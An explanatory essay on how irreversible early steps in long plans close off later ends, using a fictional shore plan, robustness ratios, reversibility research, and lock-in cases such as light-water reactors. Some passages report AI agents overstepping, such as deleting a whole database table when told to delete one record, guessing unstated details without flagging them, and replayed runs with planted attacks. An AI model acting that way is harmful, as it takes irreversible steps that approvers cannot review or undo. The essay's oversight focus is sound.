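# Irreversible first steps in long plans and the ends they close off

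## What it means for an early step to close off a later end

In a plan that runs for years, the early actions often determine which results are still possible at the end. Economists treat this as a problem of irreversible investment. Operational researchers, who apply analytic methods to the decisions of organisations, treat it as a problem of flexibility, meaning how much room a first decision leaves for later ones. It matters in practice to anyone who has to approve a plan, and more so when an artificial intelligence (AI) system drew it up. The plan covers the next few decades, but the approver is authorising what happens in the next few months.

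### A town and its shore

A fictional town owns an empty stretch of shore and asks an AI planner for a 20-year plan. The council would accept any of five results: a freight port, a fishing harbour, housing, a solar park or a restored wetland. The plan could start in one of three ways. The town could build a quay wall, the vertical face that lets ships tie up against the land. It could build a raised road with drains, so that lorries can get in and the ground dries out. Or it could lease the land, unchanged, for five years. Real plans also have a set of acceptable results and a choice of first steps.

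Each of the five results is an *end*, a final state that people might want a plan to bring about. A *means* is whatever the plan uses to get there. The quay wall is a means, since nobody on the council wants a wall for its own sake. People forget this once a wall is standing. They start asking what else could use a wall, and then choose an end to suit the means.

A *first step* is an action taken at the start of a plan, before anyone knows most of its results or what people will later want. A *commitment* is an action that limits later choices because it is costly or impossible to undo. All three of the town's first steps are commitments to some extent. Even the lease is one, because the town can't build on the land for five years without buying out the tenant, though unlike the wall, the lease ends on its own.

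An *irreversible* step is one that nobody can undo at a cost, or within a time, that those affected would accept. Irreversibility is therefore a matter of degree. *Flexibility, robustness and real options* (Dyson and Oliveira, 2007) describes a spectrum, used by the economists Abel and Eberly, that runs from free reversal to no reversal. Much investment falls in between, since a firm can resell its equipment, but perhaps for less than a replacement would cost. The town could likewise break up its quay wall, but the council, a port operator and the people who live behind the wall may differ on whether they would pay to do so.

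*Foreclosure*, finally, is the loss of an end that the town could have reached before it took the step. Some foreclosure is unavoidable and even desirable. If the shore has room for only one of the five ends, four will be gone by year 20, and a town that refused to give up any of them would build nothing. Foreclosure is a problem when the town loses ends in year one, before it has learned enough to choose among them, and especially when nobody noticed that the town was making a choice.

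### Plans are provisional, decisions bind

Jonathan Rosenhead, an operational researcher, developed a way of judging first steps based on the difference between a plan and a decision. A plan is only a provisional commitment, so the council can redraw year seven at any time before then, and it probably will. A decision commits the town permanently, or nearly so, because once the contractor pours the concrete, the money is spent. *Robustness Analysis*, the Institute for Manufacturing's short guide to Rosenhead's method, describes the method's focus as using this distinction to keep flexibility.

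Suppose the council approves a 20-year plan that begins with the quay wall. It has then committed only to the wall, and the later steps are still just planned. It therefore makes more sense to compare plans by what their first commitments leave possible than by whether the finished port looks better than the finished wetland. Rosenhead (2013), in *Robustness Analysis*, measures this as the share of acceptable final options that remain compatible with a given first commitment. Dyson and Oliveira also draw from this approach the advice to take a decision only when it becomes necessary and to leave later ones until the future has begun to unfold.

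Two things complicate the distinction between a plan and a decision. First, later steps often give the first step its value. A quay wall is of little use as a port without dredging and cranes, so a council that treats years two to 20 as only a plan may pay for a beginning that nobody finishes. Second, plans can bind a little too. Once the town announces a port, a haulage firm may buy the field next door and a school may start a course for crane drivers, and dropping the port then hurts people who relied on it. The distinction is still useful, but an approver should draw it by asking what would be hard to take back, which sometimes means treating a public announcement as a decision.

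### Three ways to lose an end

An early step can make a later end physically impossible. If building the wall removes the mud and seed bank that a marsh would grow from, the town may be unable to restore the wetland at any price. An early step can also make an end impossible within the time the plan covers. If a marsh would need 30 years to regrow, a 20-year plan can't achieve it, even though the marsh could eventually grow back.

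More often, probably, the end stays possible but becomes too expensive. Workers can dig up a road and block its drains to restore a wetland, but the cost then includes that work and the lost income from whatever has grown up along the road. An end can also lose out because an alternative gets cheaper. Once the road exists, housing is cheaper to build, so a council comparing the two on cost will lean towards housing even though the wetland costs the same as before. And if a town has only one capital budget, the first step may leave it unable to afford any end that step didn't serve.

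An early step can also lead people to stop wanting the end. If the town leases the land for five years, the local fishing crews, with no harbour in prospect, may sell their boats and take other work. The shore would be unchanged and a harbour would cost no more to build, but nobody would ask for one any longer. The lease is the gentlest of the three first steps, which suggests that even a step that leaves the land as it was can affect later choices.

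It is harder to say when a change of wishes is a loss. If residents watch birds gather on the leased land and come to prefer a wetland, they have learned something, and the town is better placed to choose. If the only people who wanted a harbour left because the first step gave them no reason to stay, a survey will show much the same change in demand. Rosenhead's method handles part of this problem. In Dyson and Oliveira's worked example, the desirability of each final state varies with outside events, such as a global boom or a shift to local production. A first step that itself alters what people want is a different problem. Physical loss and cost reduce the number of acceptable ends the town can still reach, whereas a change of wishes alters which ends are acceptable, and a count made at the start will miss that.

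An approver needs to know which kind of loss a step could cause because the remedies have little in common. Money set aside for demolition helps when a step is expensive to reverse, but not when a seed bank no longer exists or crews have moved away.

### What changes when an AI system makes the plan

People usually state an end loosely. The council might ask for a plan that makes the shore pay for itself and keeps it pleasant, and all five ends could fit that request if it is read generously. The planner has to choose one, either directly or through the steps it picks. If it chooses the freight port, the quay wall comes first for sound engineering reasons, so the choice of end looks to the council like a decision about the order of construction.

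*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) examines the same problem on a much smaller scale, in AI agents, which act through software tools as well as writing text. Its example is a payroll agent told to give Sarah a bonus. The instruction doesn't specify which Sarah, how much, or why, so an agent that guesses has made those decisions for the user. The paper also cites a failure that Microsoft's AI Red Team catalogued, in which an agent told to delete one record deleted the whole database table.

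Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's account of why such failures are hard to manage applies fairly directly to planning ports. An early irreversible action limits later corrections, so the harm from a mistake includes everything that follows from it. Guesses also accumulate, because step three relies on what was assumed at step two. And an agent typically goes ahead without recording what it didn't know, so nobody gets a chance to object. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian blame this partly on how developers score agents. Under most current scoring, an agent that guesses a missing detail correctly does as well as one that checked, while an agent that stops to ask may get no credit. Their evidence comes from database, web and office tasks, so it supports a claim about agents' habits but not about how well AI systems plan ports.

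More capable models don't necessarily avoid this difficulty. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, published in November 2026, the commentator Zvi wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression of one model, but an approver should worry most about that combination because it can lead to a technically excellent plan for an end that nobody chose.

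Towns have always given vague briefs to consultants and let them choose the steps, and most of the reasoning about first steps would also apply to a plan written by hand. But a consultant only delivers a report, while an AI agent with access to the town's accounts can write the plan and then quickly start on it, for example by filing a permit application or paying a deposit to a contractor. These steps look like administration, but either may be difficult to retract. If the agent works through them in an afternoon, it may complete the first step before anyone has finished reading the plan, and a review held after that can at best record what happened.

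### How long a task can AI agents complete?

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is expected to complete half the time. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and times them. It then runs each model six times on every task, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long it can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

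In January, a note by one of the measure's main developers at METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at around 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its set of tasks. In the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time on METR's original plot at four months; the update adds tasks that take people far longer. The trend is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked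 METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those times as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 10 hours could mean anything from about 4 hours to 23.

Results also depend heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Models do even worse on work that requires judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

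There are good reasons to distrust extrapolations from tasks of hours or days to plans of decades. METR counts a month of work as 167 hours, so 20 years of one person's labour comes to about 40,000 hours. A horizon that started at 16 hours and doubled every four months would reach that length in a little under four years. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, shows that equal multiples of human time are not equally difficult for a model. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In its January note, METR also calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught", since its tasks are self-contained while most human projects of that length require collaboration.

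Even a correct extrapolation would not predict how the shore plan will turn out. The plan takes 20 years because of tides, tenants and elections, and hardly any of that time is labour. A skilled person might write it in a few days, which is not far above the two working days at which METR's earlier tasks stopped giving reliable readings. So the town can expect a competent-looking document soon, possibly this afternoon, from a system with no measured record of how such plans turn out. The town also has only one shore, so it can't start the plan afresh, as METR can do six times with each task.

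### The questions an approver has to answer

The questions below are ordered so that each comes after the ones whose answers it depends on. For instance, nobody can estimate what it would take to undo a step before knowing which ends that would make possible again.

1. Which ends would the people affected accept? The list has to come from them, because the plan will usually describe only one.
2. Which action in the plan binds first? It may be a deposit or a permit, well before any building work.
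3. Which ends does that action close, and does it close them physically, through cost, or by changing what people want?
4. How hard would each loss be to undo, in money and in years, and who would pay?
5. What could the town learn by waiting, and what would the wait cost?
6. Would a different or smaller first step serve the plan nearly as well and leave more ends within reach?
7. Who reviews the step, and does the review come while a refusal would still change the outcome?

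## Finding which first steps close which ends

The council can find out which ends a first step closes off by working backwards from the end of the plan. It lists the ends that the people affected would accept, works out what each one needs, and checks every possible first step against those needs. An end stays open after a first step if at least one sequence of later steps can still reach it with the remaining time and money.

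On the shore, the wetland needs tides, mud, a seed bank and no drains. Housing needs drains, a road and sewers. The port and the harbour both need a wall with deep water beside it. Each end also has a latest year in which work could start. The lease takes five of the plan's 20 years, so the wetland remains possible only if a marsh can establish itself in the other 15.

Suppose that it can. Suppose also that the town has a single capital budget, that the quay wall would use up nearly all of it, and that fees from ships or fishing boats would pay for the remaining work behind the wall. The road is cheap enough to leave money for the other ends. The council then gets this table:

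| End | Quay wall | Road and drains | Five-year lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freight port | open | open | open |
| Fishing harbour | open | open | open |
| Housing | closed: no money for drains and sewers | open | open |
| Solar park | closed: no money for a grid connection | open | open |
| Restored wetland | closed: the seed bank is gone | closed: removing the road and drains costs too much | open |
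| Share kept | 2/5 | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The reasons for the marks matter as much as the marks, because whether a closed end can be reopened depends on why it closed. A government grant could make housing and the solar park possible again after the town had built the wall, but it wouldn't bring back the seed bank. If an AI planner fills in the table, the council should check the cells marked "open" at least as carefully as the others, because an end is only open if someone can describe the steps that lead to it.

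### The robustness ratio

The last row gives what operational researchers call the robustness of each first step. The idea goes back to *Robustness in Sequential Investment Decisions* (Gupta and Rosenhead, 1968), whose example was the choice of sites for new factories in an expansion programme. The scheme that looks best today may look mediocre by the time the later factories are built, so Gupta and Rosenhead wanted the early, irreversible steps to keep open as many good schemes as possible. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta (1972) developed this into a formal criterion, again using a case of factories built in sequence. They judged an initial decision by how much flexibility it left for reaching near-optimal final states, since management often wants something other than maximum profit.

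Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, a philosophical study of decisions under severe uncertainty, set out the 1972 definition. A final state counts as acceptable if it is good enough on some combination of criteria. In the notation of Rosenhead's later encyclopedia entry, S is the set of acceptable options at the end of the planning period, Sᵢ is the part of that set compatible with first commitment dᵢ, and n is the number of options in a set:

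robustness of dᵢ = n(Sᵢ) / n(S)

What people would accept also depends on how the world turns out. Rizakou (1995), in *Scenario-Robustness Methodology*, gives a version for several futures, which repeats the calculation for each one using only the ends that would be acceptable in it. In one future, a neighbouring town opens a large port and nobody needs a second. In another, the population falls and solar power loses its market, which leaves the port, the harbour and the wetland. The shore then has a robustness matrix:

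| First step | As expected | Neighbour opens a port | Population falls, solar loses its market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quay wall | 2/5 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Road and drains | 4/5 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Five-year lease | 5/5 | 4/4 | 3/3 |

In the last column, the road no longer has any advantage over the wall, because housing and the solar park were the only ends that the road kept open and the wall closed. A council that was fairly sure its population would shrink would have much less reason to prefer the road.

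The lease scores full marks everywhere, but a step that changes nothing also leaves the bad outcomes possible. Rizakou measures this with a second ratio, *debility*, which is the share of unacceptable final states that a first step leaves within reach. Suppose the council fears two results: a failed port that leaves the town in debt, and a shore washed away by storms. The wall protects the land but leaves the failed port possible, so its debility is 1/2. The road and the lease prevent neither result, so both score 2/2.

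Rizakou then combines the two ratios into one score: α times average robustness, minus (1 − α) times average debility. The decision-maker picks α between 0 and 1, where a higher value means more willingness to take risks. In the expected future, with α at 0.5, the lease scores 0, the wall −0.05 and the road −0.1. The wall now beats the road, although it keeps half as many good ends. The road moves back ahead of the wall once α exceeds about 0.56. Few councils could say whether their α was 0.5 or 0.6, so the useful finding is that the choice between wall and road depends on how much the town fears the storms.

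Rizakou also points out a weakness in the score. Averaging across futures treats them all as equally likely. Weighting the futures by probability would defeat the purpose, because planners use robustness analysis when they have no probabilities they trust. Judging each step by its worst future avoids the averaging but ignores its scores in all the others.

### How the list of ends changes the count

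The ratio also depends on how the list divides the ends. Suppose the town's housing officer splits housing into flats, family houses and sheltered homes for older people, because they have different residents and costs. The list now has seven ends, so the quay wall's ratio falls from 2/5 to 2/7 and the road's rises from 4/5 to 6/7, though neither step's effect on the shore has changed. The harbour master could reply by leaving housing whole and splitting the freight port into container, timber and gravel ports, which would put the wall's ratio at 4/7. An AI planner that writes both the list and the plan can shift the ratios in the same way without anyone intending it.

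Mogensen and Thorstad report that Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta noted in their 1972 paper that their criterion is equivalent to Laplace's rule, which treats all outcomes as equally likely when nothing is known about which will occur. Each acceptable end is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. Every entry on the list therefore carries the same weight, so listing housing as three entries triples its weight. Mogensen and Thorstad find the equivalence awkward for the wider field of planning under deep uncertainty, whose researchers mostly reject single probability assignments but may be relying on one without saying so.

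The damage is limited in the shore example because the three steps are nested. The road keeps everything the wall keeps, plus more, and the lease keeps everything the road keeps, so no way of dividing the list can put the wall ahead of the road. The ranking becomes unreliable when each of two steps keeps something that the other closes. For example, a flood bank set back from the water might keep only housing and the wetland. It would tie with the quay wall at 2/5, but if housing were split three ways, it would score 4/7 against the wall's 2/7. A council can check for nesting by reading down the columns of its table, and where it finds nesting it can ignore most arguments about how to divide the list.

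People who use the method mostly use the scores to start a discussion. Dyson and Oliveira give an example in which one first decision keeps five of six desirable end states open and another keeps two. The first scores much higher, but it rules out one end state that might be highly desirable in either of their scenarios. They quote Rosenhead's view that the analysis should prompt reflection and research among the participants, who shouldn't follow the scores slavishly. Rizakou, drawing on Rosenhead's papers from 1980, also wants planners to work from the bottom up and stop searching for a single optimum.

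Others have tried to improve the arithmetic. Wong and Rosenhead (2000), in *A rigorous definition of Robustness Analysis*, redefined the method's basic concepts and built new scores on them. A paper from UNIDO, the United Nations' industrial development organisation, has separate versions for planners who can assign probabilities and planners who can't. Rizakou applied the method to services for people with HIV and AIDS and ranked the first decisions under three formulations of what each could lead to, which at least shows whether the ranking changes with the formulation. A council could also weight the ends by their value, but its members would first have to agree on the values.

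Two habits probably help an approver more than a better formula would. The council should settle its list of ends before it sees which first step the planner prefers. It should also read the names of the ends that a step closes before it reads the fraction, because "The wall rules out the wetland, housing and solar" is harder to manipulate than 2/5.

### Testing whether an action is reversible

Another check needs no list of ends. If the town can completely undo a step, it can return to where it started and still reach any end it could reach before, except for those ruled out by the time and money spent. *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility* (Chrpa, Faber and Morak, 2021) makes this point about AI planning, in which computer programs search for sequences of actions that reach a goal. It says that reversible actions cannot lead to dead ends. An irreversible step may also leave open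 every end that anybody wants, as demolishing a rotten shed on the shore might. The town can therefore use this check to clear some steps quickly, and needs the table of ends for the rest.

Eiter, Erdem and Faber (2008), in *Undoing the effects of action sequences*, give a general form of the test. After an agent has carried out some actions, they look for a *reverse plan*, a further sequence that returns the agent to the state it was in just before those actions. If none exists, they call the actions committed choices. This differs from ordinary planning because the agent may not know exactly which state it has to return to. Eiter and colleagues also propose preparing a library of reverse plans in advance, so that an agent can look one up quickly when something goes wrong.

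Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning*, studied a stricter property called *uniform* reversibility. An action is uniformly reversible if the same reverse plan undoes it whatever the situation was when the agent acted. Granting a lease with a standard break clause comes close, since the town can use the clause in the same way whether the tenant grazes sheep or stores boats. Breaking up a quay wall doesn't, because what the town would have to rebuild depends on what was there before.

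These tests are hard to compute in general. Deciding whether an action with a single known outcome is reversible is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as deciding whether a plan exists. A computer can do it with a reasonable amount of memory, but every known method can take an astronomically long time on bad cases. *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* (Med, Morak and colleagues, 2025) covers actions with uncertain outcomes. It distinguishes *weak* reversibility, where undoing the action might work, from *strong* reversibility, where a strategy guarantees it. The weak test is still PSPACE-complete, but the strong one is EXPTIME-complete, so any method must take exponential time on some cases. For general templates of actions, such as "build X at Y", Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2026) found that some of the questions are undecidable, meaning that no program can answer them correctly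 in every case.

These results concern the worst cases among all possible problems, so an approver shouldn't make too much of them. In 2020, Morak and colleagues offered faster methods that find reverse plans for some situations and miss others. A computer could probably handle a shore plan with a few dozen steps. Describing correctly what dredging does to a mudflat is much harder, and no algorithm can fix a mistake in that description.

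The formal work is more useful for separating actions an agent can eventually undo from actions it can undo within a fixed budget, a distinction people tend to blur. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, add a budget to the test and ask whether the agent can get back for at most a given cost. In their example, a shopping agent can always undo adding an item to a cart for 1 unit. If it has placed an order and the item has shipped, the agent must return the item for 10 units, search again for 1 and add it to the cart again for 1, so getting back costs at least 12. But the item may go out of stock while the agent is adding it, which forces another search. The agent will get back eventually, but this could happen any number of times, so the cost has no upper limit.

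Two leases can differ in this way even if a planner could truthfully describe both as reversible. If the contract fixes a fee for leaving early, the town knows the most it could pay. If the town has to negotiate with the tenant, it will probably get the land back, but at a price the tenant can keep raising.

Canonaco and colleagues tested 1,871 actions from 20 benchmark domains. They found a guaranteed way back with a bounded cost for 383 and certified 158 as irreversible. Another 506, nearly all from a single domain, had a guaranteed way back with no upper limit on cost. The tests left the other 813 (43%) unclassified, even though the researchers had a complete description of every action. The domains are simplified planning puzzles, so these proportions are weak evidence about building projects. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent should get human approval wherever it lacks an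 acceptable guaranteed bound, which would cover the unclassified actions as well as the irreversible ones.

Their paper also identifies a kind of loss that money can't fix. If an action makes several possible starting states look the same, no single strategy can restore each of them. For example, after a bulldozer levels the shore, the ground no longer shows where the creeks ran, so the town can put them back only if somebody surveyed them first.

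### How reversible are the actions of today's AI agents?

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) rates the tools that AI agents use to edit files, change databases or send messages. It sets three conditions for exact restoration. The first is again a record of the earlier state, which must be complete. The second is that whoever is acting already has the power to write that state back without another person's help. The third is that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. The town's permit application would easily meet the first condition. It would fail the second if the planning office had to agree to a withdrawal, and the third as soon as the haulage firm next door read it.

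Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes. The examples from the town's administration are illustrations:

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | nothing | act alone | reading tide records |
| R1, restorable | writing back a saved state that no outsider has seen changed | act, then notify | editing a private draft with a saved copy |
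| R2, compensable | a further action with a known, limited cost | ask, or stay within an approved budget | booking a survey boat with a fixed cancellation fee |
| R3, hard to recover | a human, an outside process or open-ended effort | ask every time | changing who can use the town's accounts |
| R4, irreversible | nothing would suffice | never act alone | sending the plan to bidders |

An action that the classifier doesn't recognise goes into R4. The classes describe only recovery, so they don't replace a judgment of how serious an action is. For example, a large payment with a known refund fee is R2 but may still be a serious mistake.

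Their registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers. It labels 333 as having no effect, only 31 as restorable, and 115 of the rest as irreversible. AI helped draft these labels, and a review gives reason for caution about them. Of the review's 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. The reviewer agreed with one of the 31 restorable labels and moved the other 30 tools to a stricter class.

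This is thin evidence, as Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge. Sufi was the only reviewer and, for 139 of the 148 tools, approved batches of ratings proposed by an AI system. Some of the proposed ratings contained errors, and nobody produced a second, independent set. The 51% match rate therefore doesn't measure the registry's accuracy. Some of the disagreement came from the definitions, such as whether an automatic notification to an outsider counts as disclosure. But an approver can reasonably check "restorable" labels first, since that label lets an agent act without asking and depends on the most assumptions.

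Whether an action is rated irreversible can also depend on what the agent did before it. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, some of which contained planted attacks. They compared a simple rule, which pauses the agent before it writes anything, with a guard that also treats any action that could send data out as irreversible once the agent has read data. Of the 29 attacks they could trace to a particular action, the simple rule would have paused 18 and the guard all 29. The guard needed 1,904 approvals across 1,209 harmless runs, nine more than the simple rule. All 11 extra catches depended on treating a web page visit as a possible leak, and a replay can't show what a person would have done at the pause. Still, the results suggest that an approver who rates each step of a plan separately can miss that two steps are irreversible in combination.

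Their undo experiments give firmer evidence, though on a small scale. In one, an agent edited a file, another writer changed a different paragraph, and the experimenters then restored the copy saved before either edit. In all four versions of the test, this removed both the agent's edit and the other writer's work. In another, an agent created a database table and someone else added a row. Deleting the table returned the database exactly to its starting state, so a check against that state would have passed even though the other person's row was lost. More careful procedures kept the later work, either by merging the changes or by leaving the undo to a person when the two edits overlapped.

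Waghmare and Sufi used small artificial files on local machines and made the changes one at a time, so their tests show that this kind of loss happens but not how often. The same loss can happen outside software. Suppose the town leases the shore to someone who stores boats there. In the first year, it could buy out the lease at no cost beyond the payment to the tenant. Once a repair yard and a café have opened next door to serve the boat owners, a buyout would still return the shore as it was, but both businesses would lose their customers. When a plan describes a first step as reversible, the council should ask how long it will stay reversible and who is likely to come to depend on it in that time.

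## How investments and infrastructure become hard to reverse

The quay wall rules out keeping the wetland as soon as the contractors dig out the mud. Most commitments become hard to reverse more gradually. The boat-storage lease became harder to end only as other businesses grew up around it. Economists call this *path dependence*, meaning that early events influence later outcomes through the costs and benefits they create. *Lock-in* means that changing course has become very costly or unlikely.

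An approver therefore needs to know how fast the cost of turning back will grow, which depends on what is driving it.

### What makes turning back more expensive

Money that its owner can't recover, known as *sunk cost*, changes later comparisons with alternatives. In a made-up example, electricity from a new gas plant costs $70 per megawatt-hour, of which $40 repays the construction loan and $30 covers fuel and upkeep. Before anyone builds the plant, a wind farm at $50 is the better choice. Once the plant exists, its owner owes the $40 whether or not it runs, so a wind farm has to cost less than $30 to replace it. The owner is right to ignore the $40 and keep running the plant, unlike people who continue a failing project because they can't bear to have wasted the money.

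How long an investment stays hard to reverse depends on how long the equipment lasts. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target*, found that industry and road transport emitted similar amounts of carbon dioxide (CO2) in 2018, at 6.2 and 5.9 billion tonnes. But the industrial equipment then in use was on course to emit 162 billion tonnes over the rest of its life, against 64 billion for all transport, mainly because vehicles last about a third as long. A town that bought the wrong lorries can buy different ones when they wear out, within a few years and at little extra cost, but with a quay wall it may get that chance only once in a lifetime.

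Technologies also get better with use. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, gives the example of supersonic aircraft, which improved quickly once the early designs had spent time in the air. A rival design that nobody flies doesn't improve this way. So a planner that compares two options on their present performance is partly measuring which one people happened to pick earlier.

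Some technologies become more useful to each user as more people use them. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry, illustrates this *network effect* with railways, where a track gauge is more useful to a railway when more of its connecting lines share it. If the town laid a siding to its port, it would have to match its neighbours' gauge, even if its own engineers preferred another.

Other people then make investments that are useful only alongside the original one, as the haulage firm and the crane-driving school did when the town announced its port. Arthur thinks such additions are the most common route to lock-in. A technology suits the conditions of its day, users and supporting machinery adapt to it, and when conditions change it is too late for a better alternative to get started. The investments also wear out at different times. When the cranes are due for replacement, the wall still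 has decades left, so the town may never have a year when it could change everything cheaply at once.

Finally, people come to depend on what was built and will defend it. Dockers would vote against a council that wanted to close the port, but nobody earns a living from the wetland that could have been there instead, so the rejected ends have few defenders. Groups that defend a project can form before the council formally approves it, if enough people expect approval. Officials can become attached to the project too. *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) lists institutional and regulatory reasons, as well as commercial ones, why a major technology stays in use once people have adopted it.

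The remedy depends on which of these is the cause. Sunk cost matters less as equipment ages, and the owner of a worn-out gas plant has to compare $70 with $50 again. Network effects persist because each person who replaces old equipment still wants what everyone else has. Ending them usually takes a coordinated switch, as when all of Sweden moved from driving on the left to driving on the right on a single day in 1967.

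### Arthur's model of competing technologies

Economists had long known that a market in which success breeds success could end up in several ways. According to the Santa Fe Institute's profile *W. Brian Arthur*, Alfred Marshall remarked in 1890 that such a market would go to whichever firm first got a good start. Marshall couldn't say which firm that would be. Arthur addressed this by following the market one user at a time and treating the users' order of arrival as random. He set out this approach in the 1983 working paper and then in a journal article, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989).

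In the model, technologies A and B compete to replace something obsolete. Each user arrives when their old equipment fails, picks whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment, and keeps it. Half the users naturally prefer A and half prefer B. With simple numbers, and with *a* and *b* standing for how many people have already chosen each technology, the benefits are:

| User | Benefit from A | Benefit from B |
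|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | 10 + *a* | 7 + *b* |
| Prefers B | 7 + *a* | 10 + *b* |

At the start, everyone follows their own taste. A user who prefers B will choose A only when 7 + *a* is greater than 10 + *b*, that is, when A leads by more than three. Once A is four ahead, both kinds of user choose it. Each new choice adds to the lead, so nobody has a reason to choose B again. The same happens in reverse if B gets four ahead.

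Until then, each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. Standard results on random walks show that A has a 50% chance of winning before anyone has chosen, 62.5% if the first user prefers A, and 87.5% once it leads by three. On average, the contest is decided after 16 users. In a market of a million people, the 16 or so whose equipment happened to fail first would determine the outcome for everyone else.

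Take eight users, four of each kind. Only their order of arrival differs between these rows:

| Order of arrival | Result | Total benefit when choosing |
|---|---|---|
| The four who prefer A come first | all eight choose A | 96 |
| The four who prefer B come first | all eight choose B | 96 |
| The two kinds alternate, starting with A | four choose each | 92 |

By these totals, lock-in leaves the group slightly better off because everyone builds on the same technology, so it is not a loss in itself. It does harm when the technology that falls behind would have improved faster. Suppose each adoption of B added 2 instead of 1. If four people who prefer A came first, B would still never get started, even though everyone made a sensible choice from the options on offer. After 20 people had chosen A, the next person who prefers A would get 30 from it, but the same person would get 47 from B if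 those 20 had chosen B instead.

Delay matters in this model because the subsidy needed to get users to choose B grows with A's lead. With the original numbers and A four ahead, a user who prefers B loses only 1 by choosing it, so a subsidy slightly above 1 would be enough. When A is 20 ahead, the subsidy has to exceed 17 for that user and 23 for someone who prefers A. Arthur concluded that standard taxes and subsidies can't easily dislodge a technology that has locked in. He also warned that if a government tried to keep two such technologies in balance, small subsidies wouldn't work and large ones could drive out the leader.

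Arthur's lock-in result depends largely on the assumption that every adoption keeps helping the next user. If the gains level off, two technologies can share a market indefinitely. Some technologies get worse as adoption grows. Hydropower, for example, costs more once engineers have dammed the best sites. Cotton mills ran two kinds of spinning machine side by side until the 1920s because each suited different grades of cotton. In Arthur's model, users also can't wait, and nobody owns either technology or can cut its price to win customers. Arthur found that letting users anticipate one another's choices can make lock-in worse.

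Firms settle along the town's shore one at a time, and each changes the conditions for the next. If the first few are boat businesses, their repair yard and customers make the shore more useful to the next boat business, but their noise makes it less suitable for quiet waterfront flats.

### How light-water reactors came to dominate

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water carries away the heat and slows the neutrons that sustain the reaction. Other designs use gas and graphite, or heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors looked likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*.

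Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, explains light water's dominance with the kind of theory Arthur developed. The US Navy adopted light water early, for submarines, and put a great deal of work into it. When electricity companies began to order reactors, light water had a head start in engineering experience that its rivals couldn't make up. Britain and France spent 15 years trying to establish gas-graphite reactors. According to a history by Bupp and Derian, quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, France sold the last such plant, to Spain, in 1967, and ten years later no manufacturer offered one. By the end of 1975, Canada's heavy-water design was the only potential competitor left.

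Light water's head start is well documented, but it is harder to show that the world ended up with the wrong reactor. Cowan writes that light water is considered inferior to other technologies, and *Technology lock-in accidents* goes further, arguing that it blocked designs that were both safer and cheaper. But the rivals never accumulated a comparable operating record, and engineers who ran a hundred of them might have found faults that nobody predicted. If technologies improve through use, which is a premise of the lock-in argument, then a neglected design's present performance is weak evidence of how good it could have become.

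For someone approving a plan, the Navy's role may matter more than the verdict on the reactor. The Navy was choosing an engine for submarines, and its first step served that end well. But that step also biased the choice among ways of supplying cities with electricity, which was not the Navy's responsibility. A table like the town's, which lists only the ends its own council would accept, could miss this kind of effect.

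### Existing power plants and the 1.5 °C limit

Researchers can measure the loss of one goal of climate policy, keeping global warming to 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels. The *carbon budget* is the amount of CO2 that people can still emit before warming passes that limit. Tong and colleagues took detailed inventories of the fossil-fuel power plants, factories, vehicles and boilers that existed in 2018. They then calculated how much CO2 this equipment would emit if people used it as heavily and for as long as they had in the past, which meant 40 years for a power plant. They call the result *committed emissions*.

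Existing equipment was expected to emit 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over its remaining life. The budget at the time was 580 billion tonnes for a 50% chance of staying within 1.5 °C, and 420 billion for a 66% chance. This equipment was therefore enough to close off the 1.5 °C goal, even if nobody built another plant. Power plants that developers had proposed but not finished would have added 188 billion tonnes.

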